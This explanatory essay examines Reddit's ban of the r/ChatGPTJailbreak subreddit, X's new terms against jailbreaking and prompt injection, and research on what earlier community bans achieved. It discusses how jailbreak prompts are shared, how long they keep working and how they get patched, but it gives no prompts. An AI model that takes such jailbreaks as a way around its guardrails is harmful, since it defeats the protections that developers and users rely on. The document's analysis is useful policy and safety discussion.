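The subreddit had 229,000 members when Reddit banned it. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reported the ban within hours. The notice shown to visitors cited only Rule 8, which prohibits interfering with the normal use of Reddit. An earlier version of the rule also included an instruction not to "break the site", which sounds like a ban on technical sabotage.

Members apparently had no warning. The evidence is a post on X by a user called Max Quillren, and Reddit could have contacted the moderators without other members knowing. Before banning a community, Reddit often "quarantines" it, hiding it from search results and showing visitors a warning page. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) explain in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* that a quarantine in practice gives the community a chance to reform, which r/ChatGPTJailbreak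 does not seem to have had.

Some members and commentators guessed that Reddit closed the subreddit because jailbreak prompts might interfere with its deals to share data with companies such as OpenAI. This is conceivable, since a model trained on Reddit posts would also be trained on any jailbreaks among them. But Reddit could have left the subreddit out of the data without closing it, and the forum had been open for years.

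*r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an opinion piece on the AI blog RoboRhythms, called the ban a deliberate message that open talk of bypassing guardrails was no longer welcome. Its main evidence was that the ban came abruptly and without a proper explanation. That is weak evidence of a special motive, because Reddit banned 430,544 subreddits in the first half of 2025, or about 2,400 a day, according to TorrentFreak. Most of those bans were related to spam, however, so they are not a close match for a forum with 229,000 members.

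X was tightening its own rules that same week, and PiunikaWeb saw this as a sign of a coordinated effort by the big platforms. The two companies may have acted independently, though, since X's change was part of a general revision that also covered lawsuits and age checks.

### X's new terms

X's terms that took effect in January 2026 classify as misuse attempts to bypass the platform's controls, including through "jailbreaking" and "prompt engineering, or injection". The 2024 terms had no such wording in their list of misuse, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

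Many users probably missed the change because the company's summary, X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), did not mention jailbreaking. It referred only to "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" and stated that users were responsible for their prompts and the replies.

Both the clause and the summary refer to X's own controls and services, so X probably wants to protect its own chatbot, Grok. X could still apply the clause more widely, and PiunikaWeb reported that violators risk losing their accounts. Pliny publishes mainly on X and would lose a large audience if banned.

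The new terms also let X use prompts and replies to train its AI models. Someone who jailbreaks Grok may therefore be both breaking the rules and giving X free material to strengthen its guardrails.

### When an AI company closes an account

AI companies can act against individual jailbreakers as well as blocking their prompts. OpenAI reportedly banned Pliny's account and later reinstated it without announcing it. An automated system may have closed the account and an employee corrected the mistake, or OpenAI may have decided that it gained more from Pliny's public discoveries than from keeping Pliny out.

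OpenAI says it closes accounts for breaking its usage policies or terms of service. The common violations it lists include sexual content, scams, violence, and self-harm. Jailbreakers often ask for such content to prove that a prompt works, so they can lose their accounts even if they have no use for the answer.

The risk also depends on the company. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that some were substantially stricter than others. They were concerned with academics who use these models for research, but hobbyists also have to agree to terms.

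A ban from one company's service is inconvenient but rarely stops a determined jailbreaker, who can switch to another company's model or download an open-weight one. A ban probably hurts most when the person has paid for a subscription or, like many role-players, keeps long-running stories in the account.

### Where did the members go?

On the day of the ban, PiunikaWeb reported that Discord servers were "filling up with displaced Reddit users" and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company controls. It gave no numbers for either move.

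Even if all of the nearly 9,000 people on McCarthy's Discord server had come from r/ChatGPTJailbreak, they would be only 4 percent of the subreddit's members. But most members had probably never posted, so a server of that size could hold nearly all of the active ones.

At least one new forum also appeared. URLert, a service that checks websites for security risks, lists a site where people share prompts for bypassing the restrictions on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Someone registered its address on 20 December 2025, about two days after the ban. The site uses Lemmy, free software for hosting Reddit-like forums on one's own server, so Reddit cannot close it. Its operators present it as the work of the subreddit's community, but they may not be the former moderators.

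The new site seems to have attracted few visitors. URLert describes its traffic as low and lists it at about 1.8 millionth in Tranco, a ranking of the world's most visited websites. A forum with so little traffic can still be useful to a small group, but a beginner is much less likely to stumble on it than on a large subreddit.

Members also lost their archive, because Reddit makes a banned community's old posts inaccessible. Many of the prompts had probably stopped working, and people had copied others to prompt-sharing sites. The comments are harder to replace, because they recorded which changes did and didn't get a prompt working again.

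### What earlier Reddit bans did

Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, measured what happened after Reddit banned two other communities in 2015. The first was r/fatpeoplehate, where more than 150,000 subscribers ridiculed overweight people. The second was a racist forum with more than 20,000 subscribers.

The study matched each person who had posted at least five times in either forum with a similar Reddit user who had posted in neither. The matches came from related subreddits, had accounts about as old, had posted about as often and had received similar scores from other users. If former members changed more than their matches after the ban, the ban was probably the cause.

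| Group | Stopped posting on Reddit | Deleted account |
|---|---|---|
| r/fatpeoplehate | 21% | 12% |
| Matched users | 10% | 11% |
| Racist forum | 19% | 21% |
| Matched users | 16% | 13% |

More people left Reddit than otherwise would have, but most stayed. Those who stayed posted about as much as the matched users and used far fewer hateful words. The gap in hateful word use between the two groups shrank by 91 percent for r/fatpeoplehate and 81 percent for the racist forum, based on a short list of words that people had checked by hand. With a longer list generated by a program, which included some words that are not hateful in themselves, it shrank by 82 and 59 percent.

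Former members at least doubled their posting in hundreds of other subreddits, but hate speech there did not rise significantly. Some set up replacements with names such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit banned them or they died out within weeks. Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded that the ban had worked for Reddit, but acknowledged that it might have moved the behaviour to other websites.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined that possibility in two Reddit groups that had set up their own websites: r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who called themselves involuntarily celibate. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. The researchers compared each group's posts from the 120 days before Reddit acted with its posts on the new site in the 120 days after, more than six million posts in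 all.

Both groups became much less active. Daily posts fell by 55 percent of their earlier average for r/The_Donald and 73 percent for r/Incels, and fewer newcomers arrived. The people who remained posted more per head. To check whether the bans had made individuals more active, the researchers found 8,937 people who had kept the same username on both sites. These people had been unusually active on Reddit, and on average they posted less after moving. Posting by the most active quarter fell to about a quarter of its former level.

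Among the r/The_Donald users the researchers could track, the share of posts that a program rated toxic rose by about a third. The change among those from r/Incels was not statistically significant. A ban may therefore leave a smaller but more extreme group behind, though two communities are too few to show how often this happens.

Most research on the subject is limited by its narrow choice of communities. In *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2021) noted that earlier studies had mostly examined one or two subreddits, often chosen because they were notorious, and described the results as mixed.

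### Why jailbreakers may respond differently

In 2015, Reddit was worried about hateful posts themselves, so fewer of them meant less harm on the site. Jailbreaks take effect in chatbot conversations that other forum members never see, so Reddit could remove every jailbreak from its site without changing how many people use them. Researchers would need the AI companies' records to learn whether the ban reduced jailbreaking.

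Jailbreak communities also depend less on size. A political forum that loses half its posts loses much of its influence, but a few dozen skilled people can keep a jailbreak community working. Many of these people were probably already on Discord, where members had long developed prompts before sharing them on Reddit, so the ban took away their audience more than their place to work.

The two groups that built their own websites also had time to prepare. After Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald in 2019, its moderators opened a backup site and advertised it at the top of the subreddit. If r/ChatGPTJailbreak really had no warning, its moderators had no such chance to direct members to a new site. The members would then have scattered, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did not study scattered groups. They say private channels, such as those on Telegram, are harder to study, both technically and ethically.

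Some of these differences suggest that the ban may have partly worked. Jailbreaks stop working when developers patch them, so casual users need a steady supply of new ones. People banned from a hate forum can keep their views without it, but someone with an outdated prompt and no forum may give up. The ban could therefore have greatly affected the people who copied jailbreaks, even if it had little effect on the experts who wrote them.

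### Do open forums help or harm?

One argument for closing these forums is that they spread jailbreak methods to people who would never have found them otherwise. The growth of r/ChatGPTJailbreak fits this argument. It had 17 times as many members when Reddit closed it as in 2023, and anyone with a search engine could read it. In its research on character chatbots, Graphika also found that a few experts supplied jailbreaks to many people who could not have written them.

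This evidence shows that forums make jailbreaks easier to get, but it doesn't show that they increase harm. Many readers wanted a story or a joke. Someone with a harmful purpose could also have found prompts on a prompt-sharing site. Nobody appears to have measured how many people would never have jailbroken a chatbot without Reddit.

RoboRhythms argues for keeping the forums open because public discussion lets outsiders see where guardrails fail, whereas a ban pushes the same activity into places that are harder to watch. It adds that members of closed groups have fewer people to challenge bad ideas. The piece offers no data for these claims, but there is other evidence that outsiders learn from public posts. Pliny and John V say that AI companies and security start-ups already learn from jailbreaks that people post openly. Shen and colleagues could trace the spread of jailbreaks only because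 people had posted them where researchers could download them.

The "Anarchy" family of prompts circulated on Discord for months but disappeared soon after reaching Reddit. This is the best evidence that secrecy makes a jailbreak last, but it is only one family, and something other than publicity may have ended it.

Developers can still learn about jailbreaks without Reddit. They can examine conversations on their own services, pay red teams and join Discord servers that admit anyone. A public forum helps by showing which prompts people consider worth copying, which may be hard to spot among millions of ordinary conversations. It is least useful for the most valuable discoveries, which skilled jailbreakers may sell to a client or, as Pliny did in July 2026, decide to withhold.

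The argument that open forums restrain their members is weaker. McCarthy never saw a prompt on r/ChatGPTJailbreak threatening enough to remove, so there is little evidence that the forum kept dangerous material out of circulation. Members may have talked each other out of bad ideas in the comments, but the ban has made those comments much harder to check.

AI companies could test part of this dispute with records they already have. If the forum had been supplying people who could not find jailbreaks elsewhere, attempts using its best-known prompts should have fallen in the weeks after the ban. If closed groups are harder to watch, companies should have taken longer to notice new jailbreaks since the ban. The first test would be difficult because people can also abandon a prompt after it is patched, so a company would have to look at prompts that still worked.
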